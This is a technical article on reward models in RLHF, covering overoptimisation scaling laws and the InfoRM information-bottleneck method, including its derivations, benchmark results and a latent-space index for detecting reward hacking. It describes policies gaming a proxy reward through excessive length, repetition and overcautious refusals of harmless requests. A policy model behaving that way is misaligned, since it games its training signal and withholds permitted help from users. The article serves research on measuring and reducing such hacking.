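# Information-Theoretic Objectives and Hidden-State Regularisation for Reward Models

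## Reward models and why they misjudge unfamiliar responses

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number as a score, with higher scores for better responses. Developers train it on comparisons in which people chose between two responses, then use its scores to improve a second language model, called the policy, which writes the responses. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People cannot grade every response the policy produces during training, so the reward model grades them instead. It scores responses fairly well when they resemble those in the comparisons but often misjudges those that don't, and the policy steadily produces more of these unfamiliar responses as it trains.

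### Training on comparisons

Each training example consists of a prompt, the response that an annotator chose and the response that the annotator rejected. Comparisons are easier to collect than grades. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes that an annotator may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1, but can often say which of two answers is better. What the reward model learns depends heavily on where the rejected responses come from. If they are all obviously bad, the model can learn to recognise a tidy format or a proper refusal but learn little about subtle factual errors.

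The network starts from an existing language model, the backbone, which has been pretrained on general text and has usually also undergone supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations (the SFT model). Developers add a reward head, a small layer or network with randomly initialised weights. The backbone processes the prompt and response together, its last transformer layer produces a vector of activations (the hidden state), and the head turns this vector into the score. In the standard design, which *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes as its starting point, the head is a single linear layer.

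Training a reward model normally changes the backbone as well as the head. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) also tested training only a nonlinear head on a frozen backbone, using a model of 2 billion parameters and 400,000 comparisons. This reward model ranked 63.8% of held-out pairs correctly, against 72.1% when the whole network was trained. However, training the whole network with a randomly initialised head can distort the features learned in pretraining, a problem that the paper's own method, GRM, aims to reduce.

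The standard loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a person prefers one response to another at σ(gap), where the gap is the difference between the two scores and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid function. The Bradley-Terry loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotator's actual choice:

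loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen response, y⁻ the rejected one and r the score. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.693. A gap of 1 in favour of the chosen response gives a probability of 0.731 and a loss of 0.313, while the same gap in favour of the rejected response gives a loss of 1.313. At a gap of 3 in favour of the chosen response, the loss is 0.049. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude 1 − σ(gap), which falls from 0.5 at equal scores to 0.05 at a gap of 3. It never reaches zero, so training can keep widening gaps between responses that the model already ranks correctly.

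Only the difference between the two scores enters this loss. Add any constant c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x, and it cancels:

[r(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + c(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

A score of 4 has no meaning by itself, and the comparisons do not determine whether a 4 on one prompt is better than a 3 on another. A gap of 1 between two responses to the same prompt means that the model predicts a 73% chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred. The loss does not constrain the score of a response that resembles nothing in the data, so the network extrapolates.

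### How developers use the score

The simplest use is best-of-n sampling. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. No weights change. The distribution of delivered responses does change, however, and researchers measure by how much with the KL divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over responses from the new distribution. For best-of-n the usual formula is

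KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

in nats, the unit that belongs to natural logarithms. The derivation takes two steps. Rank all possible responses by score and let u, between 0 and 1, be the fraction of the policy's output that ranks below a given response. One ordinary sample has u spread evenly over that range, whereas the best of n samples has density n·u^(n−1). The average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n. For n = 405 the formula gives 6.004 − 0.998, or about 5.0 nats. Divergence grows slowly with n: 1,000 samples give 5.9 nats and 60,000 give 10.

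Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, for which the true divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.693 for any n. The formula is close to the true divergence when the n samples are unlikely to contain duplicates, which is the case for long open-ended answers but not for yes-or-no questions. Mroueh (2024) derives the same bound using a different method in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*.

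Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy's weights. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples responses, scores them and makes high-scoring ones more likely, over many rounds. To keep the policy near its starting point, developers subtract a KL penalty from the score:

total reward = r(x, y) − η · KL(policy ‖ SFT model)

The coefficient η sets the price of moving away. This objective has an exact solution, which Zhao derives with a Lagrange multiplier: the best policy gives each response its probability under the SFT model times exp(r(x, y)/η), divided by a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. PPO only approximates it, but the formula makes the stakes plain. Take two responses that the SFT model is equally likely to write, one scoring 1 higher than the other. With η = 1 the optimal policy writes the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often;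 with η = 0.1 it does so about 22,000 times as often. If the gap of 1 was the reward model's mistake, the policy multiplies the mistake by the same factor. (The arbitrary constant c(x) does no harm in either use, because it leaves the winner of best-of-n unchanged and cancels in the exact solution.)

### Why optimisation leaves the training data behind

Reward models are typically trained on comparisons between two ordinary samples from a policy. Best-of-405 sampling instead returns a response that, on average, ranks in the top 0.25% by the reward model's own scores. In a set of 100,000 comparisons between independent samples, about 500 of the 200,000 responses would rank that high, and the expected number of pairs containing two of them is below one. The data therefore include almost no examples of what picking the best of many candidates requires, which is distinguishing excellent responses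 from those that merely score well. Reinforcement learning adds to the difficulty because each update starts from the previous policy, so training can end in responses that the SFT model would almost never write.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) classifies these failures using a taxonomy of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The mildest failure is noise. If the score equals true quality plus an independent normal error, selecting for a high score selects for both quality and error, in proportion to their variances. With equal variances, a response that scores 2 above average is on average only 1 better. The improvement is smaller than the score indicates, but quality still rises with the score. Quality falls only if its relation to the score changes as responses move away from the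 training data. Suppose longer answers are better throughout the training comparisons, so the reward model scores length. Past some point, extra length adds nothing to quality, but the score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues note that they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short one was preferable.

Length is the standard example of a spurious feature, a property that predicts the labels without being what people value. Miao and colleagues attribute much of reward models' misjudgment of unfamiliar responses to such features, because several different scoring rules can fit the same comparisons equally well, including one that relies on length. They propose an information bottleneck, an objective that keeps the information in the hidden representation that is relevant to the label and discards other information about the input.

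To state such an objective one needs mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty here means entropy, H, the average of −log₂ of the probability of the outcome, in bits. For a label Y and a feature X,

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y given X)

Suppose annotators prefer the longer response in 70% of pairs, and the data list the two responses in random order. The label is then equally likely to favour the first or second response, so its entropy is 1 bit. Knowing which response is longer reduces the entropy to H(0.7) = −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.881 bits. Length therefore provides 1 − 0.881 = 0.119 bits of information about the label. This would be zero if annotators preferred the longer response in 50% of pairs and 0.531 bits at 90%.

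Suppose every pair contains one long response and one short one, annotators prefer the long one 70% of the time, and a reward model sees only length. The average Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the model scores the long response log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847 higher, which reduces the loss from 0.693 to 0.611. The reduction of 0.082 nats, or 0.119 bits, equals the mutual information between length and preference. Using length therefore lowers the standard loss whether annotators like length itself or the detail that tends to come with it. Mutual information doesn't distinguish between these cases either, so a method that uses it to remove spurious features needs other information to tell them apart.

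### The gold-model simulation

Detecting a fall in quality while the score rises requires knowing the true quality of thousands of responses, and human labels at that volume are expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, which labelled the response it scored higher in each pair as the better one. They used 100,000 of these comparisons, with a tenth held back for validation, to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score. Before comparing scores, they shifted each model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, which is allowed because adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change its preferences.

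The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed, peaked and declined, and this pattern is what the literature calls reward overoptimisation or reward hacking. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two short formulas fit the gold curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero gain at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. They interpret α as mostly the effect of noise and β as mostly failure outside the training distribution. For best-of-n, β shrank smoothly as the proxy reward model got larger. Training on more comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies hardly beat chance.

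In these experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy score attainable at a given divergence but didn't change the gold score, so its effect was like that of early stopping. If this holds generally, a penalty on the policy controls only how far it diverges during training, and raising the gold score at a given divergence requires a better reward model. The researchers warn that the finding may depend on their PPO settings, and later comparisons of reward models usually include a KL penalty anyway.

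The overoptimisation curve originally came from this simulation, and many experiments on new training methods copy its design with other models. The design's weakness is that the gold and proxy models share an architecture and probably some errors, and the gold model's labels imperfectly reflect what people want. Bringing a proxy closer to the gold model therefore shows only that a method can recover the gold model's scoring from its labels.

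The models of 2022 are small and old by present standards, but a recent repetition supports the main findings. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. It recorded the highest gold gain that best-of-n could reach with each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. That peak grew linearly with √(log M), with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. Plain log M fitted the smallest proxy about as well, at 0.990, but the data favoured the square root more clearly for the larger ones. The growth is slow under either fit, since 500 times as many comparisons raise √(log M) only from 2.53 to 3.55.

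Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit of this form on what any method can extract from M comparisons. Their model assumes that the quality of each response is independent of every other's, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. The limit therefore doesn't settle what training methods can achieve, since networks are trained on comparisons in order to carry information from the compared responses to new ones. A method that does this better could in principle raise the gain without more data, but whether any does is an empirical question.

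### Three things called generalisation

Papers on reward models use three different measurements to support claims of better generalisation. Same-source accuracy is the share of held-out pairs, from the same collection as the training data, on which the reward model ranks the chosen response higher. Other-source accuracy is the same share on pairs from a different collection, with different prompts and response writers. These responses are out-of-distribution (OOD) in the ordinary sense. Optimised-policy quality is the quality of responses after best-of-n or reinforcement learning against the reward model, as judged by a gold model, humans or a strong language model used in place of humans.

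A reward model's accuracy on pairs from its own source is not directly comparable with its accuracy on pairs from another source, because test sets differ in difficulty and in how far their annotators agree. The standard reward model of Yang and colleagues scored 72.1% on held-out pairs from its own source, a large collection called Unified-Feedback, and 73.4% on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from elsewhere. The higher second score probably doesn't mean that the model judges unfamiliar responses better than familiar ones. Other-source accuracy is informative only when two reward models are tested on the same set.

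Neither accuracy is enough to determine the quality of the optimised policy. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence of a link, since proxies with equal validation loss performed about equally well under best-of-n, whether the low loss came from size or from data. However, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can still make reinforcement learning arbitrarily slow. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all scores by a thousand leaves accuracy unchanged but nearly eliminates the differences from which PPO learns. Best-of-n would not be affected, so which of two reward models is better can depend on how they are used. Optimised-policy quality is the most direct evidence about unfamiliar responses, because optimisation itself produces them. It also takes the most resources to obtain and is the most sensitive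 to errors in the final judging.

Two simple remedies serve as baselines in the experiments. An ensemble trains several reward models and takes the average of their scores or, more cautiously, the minimum. Weight averaging also trains several models but averages their parameters into a single network, so scoring takes no more compute than with one model. Yang and colleagues trained an ensemble of three on 400,000 comparisons, using three times the compute needed to train a single model. The ensemble gained 0.7 points over the single model on held-out pairs from the same source and 3.4 points on HHH-Alignment.

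## InfoRM: training the reward model through an information bottleneck

InfoRM, proposed by Miao and colleagues, builds an information bottleneck into a single reward model. It puts a short, noisy vector between the backbone and the score, and adds a penalty on the information this vector carries about the prompt and response. Miao and colleagues expect the penalty to remove spurious features such as length, so that the reward model judges unfamiliar responses better.

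### The objective

Let X be a prompt with two responses in random order, Y the label recording which response the annotator chose, and S the representation that the network computes from X. InfoRM's objective is to maximise

I(S; Y) − β I(X; S given Y)

The first term is the information that S provides about the label. The second is the information that S carries about the input beyond what the label accounts for, which Miao and colleagues use to measure content irrelevant to preference. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalises that content.

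The network computes S from X without access to Y, so S provides no information about Y that X doesn't already provide. In symbols, I(Y; S given X) = 0, and the three variables form a chain, Y–X–S. Mutual information obeys a chain rule, which gives two ways to expand the information that S carries about X and Y together:

I(X, Y; S) = I(X; S) + I(Y; S given X) = I(X; S)

I(X, Y; S) = I(S; Y) + I(X; S given Y)

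The left-hand sides are the same, so I(X; S given Y) = I(X; S) − I(S; Y). Substituting this into the objective gives

(1 + β) I(S; Y) − β I(X; S)

This objective is the classical information bottleneck, up to a constant factor. Dividing by 1 + β doesn't change which representation is best, and leaves I(S; Y) minus β/(1 + β) times I(X; S). With β = 0.1, a nat of information about the input is worth keeping only if it brings at least 0.091 nats of information about the labels in the training data. The penalty applies to all information about the input, although the original form of the objective can suggest that it applies only to irrelevant content.

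### From the objective to a loss

Neither term can be computed directly. I(S; Y) depends on the true probability of the label given S, and I(X; S) depends on how S is distributed over all possible inputs. Miao and colleagues therefore maximise a variational lower bound on the objective.

InfoRM starts by replacing I(X; S given Y) with I(X; S), which is never smaller. This lowers the objective by β I(S; Y). A label with two possible values carries at most 0.693 nats, so the reduction is small, at most 0.069 nats at β = 0.1.

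For the label term, let q(y given s) be the probability that the network assigns to the label. The average of log q can't exceed the average log of the true probability, because the difference between the two is a KL divergence, which is never negative. It follows that

I(S; Y) ≥ H(Y) + average of log q(Y given S)

H(Y) depends only on the data, so it doesn't affect training. If q follows the Bradley-Terry model, the average of −log q is the Bradley-Terry loss, and maximising the bound is the same as minimising this standard loss. With H(Y) = 0.693, an average loss of 0.5 on new pairs from the same source would imply that S carries at least 0.193 nats about the label.

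For the input term, I(X; S) is the average KL divergence between the distribution of S for one input, p(s given x), and its distribution over all inputs, p(s). Miao and colleagues replace the unknown p(s) with a fixed reference r(s), the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. The result is

average KL( p(s given x) ‖ r(s) ) = I(X; S) + KL( p(s) ‖ r(s) )

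The last term is never negative, so this average overestimates the information, and minimising it pushes an upper limit on I(X; S) down.

The bottleneck works only if the representation is noisy, because a vector of exact real numbers could encode an entire response in its decimal places. Noise limits how many inputs the vector can distinguish. InfoRM's encoder consists of the backbone and a linear layer that turns the hidden state into 2K numbers, K means m and K variances v. The representation of a response is a random draw from the normal distribution with these means and variances. A small network, g, then turns the draw into a score.

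Training needs the gradient of the loss with respect to m and v, and a random draw has no gradient. The reparameterisation trick solves this by moving the randomness outside the network. For each response, the training code draws a vector ε from the standard normal distribution and computes

s = m + √v · ε

This s has the required distribution and is an ordinary differentiable function of m and v. The complete loss for one comparison is

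loss = −log σ( g(s⁺) − g(s⁻) ) + β (KL⁺ + KL⁻)

where KL⁺ and KL⁻ are the divergences from the standard normal for the chosen and rejected responses. They add because the encoder processes the responses separately, with independent noise. Under this definition the score is itself random, so two scorings of the same response differ unless the developer fixes ε, for example at zero.

### How much information the penalty allows

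The divergence of a normal distribution with independent dimensions from the standard normal has an exact formula:

KL = ½ · sum over dimensions of (m² + v − 1 − log v)

If a response's representation has two dimensions, with mean (1, 0) and variance (0.25, 1), the first dimension contributes ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.818 nats to the KL term, of which 0.5 comes from the shifted mean and 0.318 from the reduced noise. The second dimension contributes nothing because its distribution matches r(s), which is the same for every input, so it also carries no information about the response. With β = 0.1, this response adds 0.082 to the loss, which is as much as a reward model based only on length reduced the Bradley-Terry loss in the earlier example, where annotators preferred the longer response 70% of the time.

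The same comparison limits how much information the representations can carry in total. A network that ignores its input and gives every representation mean 0 and variance 1 has no penalty and, with equal scores, a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.693. A network trained to the minimum of InfoRM's loss can't have a higher total loss than this, so β times its average penalty per pair is at most 0.693. At β = 0.1, the two representations in a pair therefore carry at most 6.93 nats (10 bits) together on average. If the Bradley-Terry loss is still 0.5 after training, the limit is 1.93 nats (2.8 bits). At β = 0.001, both limits are 100 times higher.

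These limits make β far more important than the number of dimensions. A 128-dimensional vector that carries only a few bits is mostly noise. Miao and colleagues tried 32, 64 and 128 dimensions and β values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and got the best policies with 128 dimensions and β = 0.1. Both values are the largest in the stated search range, so the conference paper does not show whether larger ones would have done better.

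### The simulation

Miao and colleagues first tested InfoRM in a gold-model simulation modelled on Gao and colleagues' design. For the gold model, they trained Vicuna-7B, a chat model, as a reward model on 20,000 comparisons from AlpacaFarm, a dataset made for such simulations. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. After fine-tuning on 10,000 demonstrations, it wrote two responses to each of 20,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the better one. The proxy reward models were Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers also made a second version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among annotators. They then optimised the policy with PPO on another 20,000 AlpacaFarm instructions.

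With the standard 1.4-billion-parameter proxy, the gold score eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising, and the flipped labels made this much worse. With InfoRM, both scores rose throughout training, with or without flipped labels. InfoRM produced a higher final gold score than the standard model at each proxy size, and its results improved as the proxy got larger. A KL penalty on the policy improved the standard model's final gold score up to a coefficient of about 0.001, but stronger penalties reduced it, and no setting matched InfoRM.

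The experiment with flipped labels is a weak test of whether a method ignores spurious features, because random flips weaken every feature's relation to the label in the same proportion. When 25% of labels are flipped, a feature that agreed with 90% of the original labels agrees with 70% of the new ones (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25), whether the feature is length or factual accuracy. Resistance to flipped labels therefore shows that a method copes with random errors, not that it ignores features that mislead systematically.

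Another experiment by Miao and colleagues is more relevant to unfamiliar responses. They ran PPO on instructions from Flan, a separate collection, using proxies trained on AlpacaFarm with flipped labels. The final gold score fell sharply with the standard proxy and stayed relatively stable with InfoRM. This is direct evidence of better optimisation on unfamiliar prompts, but the gold model was also trained on AlpacaFarm, so Flan was outside its training data too.

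### Tests judged by GPT-4

The next experiments used human comparisons and had no gold model. Miao and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, optimised a policy against each one, and had GPT-4 compare the policies' responses. GPT-4 judged every pair twice, once in each order, to cancel any bias towards the first or second position.

On Anthropic-Helpful, the helpfulness half of the test data, the InfoRM policy won 54.5% of comparisons with the standard model's policy, tied 33.5% and lost 12.0%. On Anthropic-Harmless, it won 54.2% and lost 13.3%. On a separate summarisation task, for which the researchers trained new models, it won 70.4% and lost 11.6%. The comparison was reasonably fair, because Miao and colleagues tried three learning rates for the standard model and reported the one at which it did best against InfoRM. At the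 other two, InfoRM won 59.9% and 64.1% of comparisons on Anthropic-Helpful.

The margins were smaller on AlpacaFarm, the only set of dialogue prompts from outside the training collection. There InfoRM won 45.1% and lost 23.5% of comparisons against the standard model, and won 38.5% and lost 26.3% when the standard model's policy had a KL penalty. Against weight averaging it won 30.3% and lost 29.2%, practically a draw. Combining the two methods helped on these prompts, where InfoRM with weight averaging won 37.9% and lost 21.1% against weight averaging alone.

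### Results on four other base models

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B in an extended journal version, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They trained the reward models on the same Anthropic comparisons and added PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety prompts from another source, to the tests. They also changed the PPO prompt mix to half helpfulness and half harmlessness.

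InfoRM won more often than it lost against the standard reward model without a KL penalty in all 16 combinations of base model and test set. Its win rate ranged from 40.5% to 75.5% and its loss rate from 5.1% to 20.1%. It also won more often than it lost in all 64 comparisons with three kinds of ensemble and with weight averaging. The closest of these was with a score-averaging ensemble on Qwen2.5-7B and AlpacaFarm, where InfoRM won 33.2% and lost 24.3%.

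The results were mixed when the standard model's policy had a KL penalty. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that InfoRM won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Base model | Anthropic-Helpful | Anthropic-Harmless | AlpacaFarm | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4 / 9.9 | 34.9 / 28.4 | 45.2 / 19.9 | 39.6 / 24.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5 / 9.1 | 37.6 / 32.9 | 61.5 / 13.4 | 39.6 / 32.0 |
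| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 / 14.7 | 29.7 / 37.8 | 44.8 / 19.5 | 31.5 / 35.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1 / 12.1 | 25.1 / 27.3 | 56.4 / 10.6 | 24.0 / 27.1 |

InfoRM lost more often than it won in four of the 16 comparisons, all on harmlessness data. The largest gap was with Qwen2.5-7B on Anthropic-Harmless, where it won 29.7% and lost 37.8%. These results contradict the claim in the table captions that InfoRM is consistently superior. In the text, Miao and colleagues acknowledge that some reward hacking remains on harmlessness data. They tracked GPT-4's verdicts during PPO and found that InfoRM's results stayed stable on Anthropic-Helpful and AlpacaFarm but declined late in training on Anthropic-Harmless.

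The four losses are weaker evidence against InfoRM than they look, because its policy had no KL penalty in these comparisons, while its opponent's did. The tables don't directly compare the two reward models with a KL penalty on both policies, but they compare each with a third policy, trained with InfoRM and a different penalty, IBL, which "Using InfoRM's representation to detect and penalise reward hacking" describes. On Anthropic-Harmless, the IBL policy's wins exceeded its losses by 23 to 27 points against the standard model with a KL penalty on three of the base models, and by 6.8 points on Qwen2.5-7B. Against InfoRM with a KL penalty, the margin was only 4.1 to 6.1 points on all four. GPT-4's preferences may not be consistent across opponents, but these margins suggest that InfoRM is the better reward model for harmlessness too when both policies have the same constraint. The results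 also mean that a policy trained with InfoRM still needs a constraint.

In a supplementary test in the extended version, Miao and colleagues used twice as many helpfulness prompts as harmlessness prompts, which they call a setting with a lower risk of hacking. The results are nearly identical to those in the conference paper, including 54.5% wins and 12.0% losses on Anthropic-Helpful, so the two tables almost certainly report the same runs. If they do, InfoRM's clear win over the KL-penalised model on Anthropic-Harmless in the conference paper, 44.3% to 11.4%, came from the lower-risk setting. With equal shares of the two prompt types, the corresponding result on Llama2-7B was 34.9% to 28.4%.

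### Accuracy on unfamiliar pairs

Both papers also tested the reward models' accuracy on data from other sources, which doesn't depend on PPO. In the conference paper, Miao and colleagues found that InfoRM raised accuracy from 65.38% to 66.63% on AlpacaEval, a set of comparisons, and from 40.63% to 46.87% on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions.

The extended version covers four base models and four tests from other sources. RewardBench and HelpSteer are general tests of response quality, while RM-Bench focuses on subtle errors and differences of style. Each cell gives the standard model's percentage accuracy, then InfoRM's.

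| Base model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | TruthfulQA | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.9 → 68.7 | 62.1 → 63.3 | 40.6 → 46.9 | 57.6 → 60.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 68.9 → 71.2 | 61.1 → 61.5 | 44.0 → 45.3 | 59.8 → 62.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.0 → 72.1 | 61.8 → 62.2 | 47.9 → 50.4 | 60.3 → 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3 → 78.5 | 65.6 → 66.2 | 53.9 → 54.5 | 59.7 → 62.3 |

InfoRM scored higher in all 16 comparisons, by 2.0 points on average. On held-out pairs from the training source, the two methods were within 0.4 points of each other in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was Llama3-8B with Anthropic-Harmless, where InfoRM scored 2.4 points higher. This pattern would be expected if InfoRM specifically improves judgement of unfamiliar responses, and it is the most direct evidence that it does.

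However, the gains are modest, and the table has no margins of error. The largest average gain was 3.5 points, for Llama2-7B, the oldest of the four base models, and the smallest was 1.3, for Qwen2.5-7B. Miao and colleagues did not include ensembles or weight averaging in this test, so it is unclear whether InfoRM's gain is larger than the gains from those methods.

It is also unclear which part of InfoRM produces the gain. InfoRM replaces the standard linear reward head with a noisy representation and a small nonlinear network, and adds the information penalty. The accuracy tests do not include a model with the new head but without the penalty. The best available substitute is the effect of β on PPO. On Llama2-7B and Anthropic-Helpful, an indicator of reward hacking computed from InfoRM's representation rose sharply late in training when β was below 0.1, but not at 0.1 or above. The penalty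 therefore seems to matter for policy training. Miao and colleagues recommend 0.1 over larger values to avoid losing useful information, which also settles the question left open by the conference paper's search range.

### Why compression need not remove length

Miao and colleagues attribute InfoRM's results to removing information irrelevant to human preference, with length as their main example. But InfoRM's objective consists only of mutual information terms, which alone can't separate length from the detail that annotators value.

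A simple case shows exactly when compression removes length. Suppose again that every pair contains one long and one short response, that annotators prefer the longer one with probability p, and that length is the only feature available. By a known inequality for binary variables, the information S carries about the label is at most (2p − 1)² times the information it carries about which response is longer. At p = 0.7, each nat of information about length can therefore reduce the Bradley-Terry loss by up to 0.16, and the reduction per nat is close to this limit when S carries only a little information about length. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 per nat, so keeping some information about length lowers the total loss, and compression does not remove it all. At this β, compression would remove length only if annotators preferred the longer response in fewer than about 66% of pairs, and it would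 then also remove a genuine sign of quality that was equally predictive.

Compression is more likely to work in real reward models because they have other features to draw on. Suppose annotators care only about detail and prefer the more detailed response 80% of the time, and that the more detailed response is the longer one in five pairs out of six. The longer response then wins 70% of the time (0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6). If the network can tell perfectly which response is more detailed, length adds no information about the label. Miao and colleagues' argument works when length is redundant in this way, because InfoRM's penalty gives the network an incentive to remove it from the hidden state, while the standard loss does not.

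This depends, however, on how well the network recognises detail. If it misjudges detail in a quarter of the pairs, its judgement agrees with the annotator's only 65% of the time. Length, which agrees 70% of the time, is then the better guide, and a reward model that uses both to minimise its loss will give length more weight. This case is probably common, because spurious features tend to be easier to measure than the qualities people value. If length and detail coincide in every training pair, a rule based on either needs the same single bit, so compression does not favour the right one.

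However, Miao and colleagues measured average response length during PPO on about a dozen datasets and found that policies trained against InfoRM wrote significantly shorter responses than those trained against the standard model. The extended version reports the same result with Llama2-7B on AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful. The shorter responses don't seem to have been worse, since InfoRM's policies also won most of the comparisons judged by GPT-4. Miao and colleagues also describe fewer refusals of harmless requests, another habit that policies can pick up from a reward model, but they support this with selected examples.

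The result shows that the optimised policy exploited length less, but not that InfoRM's representation contains less information about length. The researchers compared policies after equal numbers of training steps, and a policy that had moved less far from the SFT model would also have lengthened its responses less. Comparing lengths at equal KL divergence would separate these explanations, as would checking how InfoRM's score changes when a response becomes longer without becoming better. RM-Bench, which focuses on style, comes closest to such a check, and InfoRM's gains there were the smallest of the four tests, at 0.4 to 1.2 points. Explicitly penalising information about length avoids this difficulty but requires naming the feature in advance ("DIR: removing a named bias from the hidden states").

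### The generalisation bound

Both InfoRM papers also cite a theorem as a guarantee. Its proof is in *Information-Theoretic Odometry Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and Tao, 2022), which concerns estimating a vehicle's motion from cameras and other sensors. For n training examples, the theorem states that

expected value of (true loss − training loss) ≤ η^(L/2) · √( 2c² · I(X; S) / n )

Here L is the number of layers in which information is lost, η is a constant below 1, and c measures how widely the loss varies. Cutting I(X; S) to a quarter halves the bound, which appears to justify InfoRM's penalty. The InfoRM papers have log I(X; S) instead of I(X; S). This must be a misprint, because the logarithm is negative when I(X; S) is below 1 nat, and its square root is then not real.

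The theorem assumes that the prediction is a one-to-one function of the input and the network's parameters. *Information-Theoretic Odometry Learning* concedes that this can be conservative for real-world data. The assumption is a more serious problem for InfoRM because, if every input leads to a different prediction, S, from which the network computes the prediction, must identify the input. I(X; S) then equals the full entropy of the inputs, and no penalty can reduce it. The 20,000 instructions in the simulation alone have an entropy of 14.3 bits if all are equally likely, while InfoRM's loss at β = 0.1 allows at most 10 bits per pair. A reward model that compresses as intended therefore violates the theorem's assumption.

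Even without this problem, the bound would not cover unfamiliar responses. The true loss in the bound is an average over the distribution that supplied the training examples, so the bound limits only the gap between the loss on training pairs and the loss on new pairs from the same source. PPO and best-of-n produce responses from a different distribution, where the theorem places no limit on the loss. In Miao and colleagues' accuracy tests, InfoRM made little difference on new pairs from the training source, and its consistent gains were on pairs from other sources, which a bound of this kind does not cover.

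## Using InfoRM's representation to detect and penalise reward hacking

InfoRM's training does not guarantee sensible scores for responses far from the training comparisons, so developers need a way to notice when a policy starts producing them. Miao and colleagues compare InfoRM's short latent vectors for the policy's responses with those for the SFT model's responses, and treat large deviations as a sign of reward hacking. In the extended version, they also subtract from the reward a penalty for this deviation. The comparison detects unfamiliar responses and the penalty discourages the policy from writing them, but neither improves how InfoRM ranks them.

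### Where the hacked responses lie

For the conference paper, Miao and colleagues collected responses from policies before and after PPO and passed them through InfoRM's encoder. They gave GPT-4 each prompt and response and asked it to judge whether the response was hacked, using three criteria: severe repetition, refusing a harmless request out of excessive caution, and straying far from the question. They then plotted the encoder's output vectors with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions and keeps near neighbours together but distorts larger distances.

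Most of the responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked lay outside the region occupied by the SFT responses. Policies trained against InfoRM produced far fewer of these outliers than policies trained against the standard reward model. This pattern held on 16 prompt datasets, and in the extended version on 15 datasets with each of four base models.

Miao and colleagues did not find the same pattern in the standard reward model. Its vectors were more scattered, and some outliers were responses that GPT-4 had not labelled as hacked. The researchers attribute the difference to InfoRM's compression, but their evidence is a visual comparison of two plots. InfoRM's vectors also have only 128 numbers, whereas the hidden state of a model such as Llama2-7B has 4,096. The hacked responses remained outliers at every β they tried, so the short vector may matter more than the information penalty. InfoRM's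 reward head trained with β = 0 would be the natural control.

### The Cluster Separation Index

The Cluster Separation Index (CSI), from the conference paper, turns the plots into a number in three steps:

1. Group the policy's vectors into clusters with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins nearby points and needs no preset number of clusters, and average each cluster to find its centre.
2. Measure the ordinary (Euclidean) distance from each centre to the nearest SFT vector.
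3. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster and add up the results.

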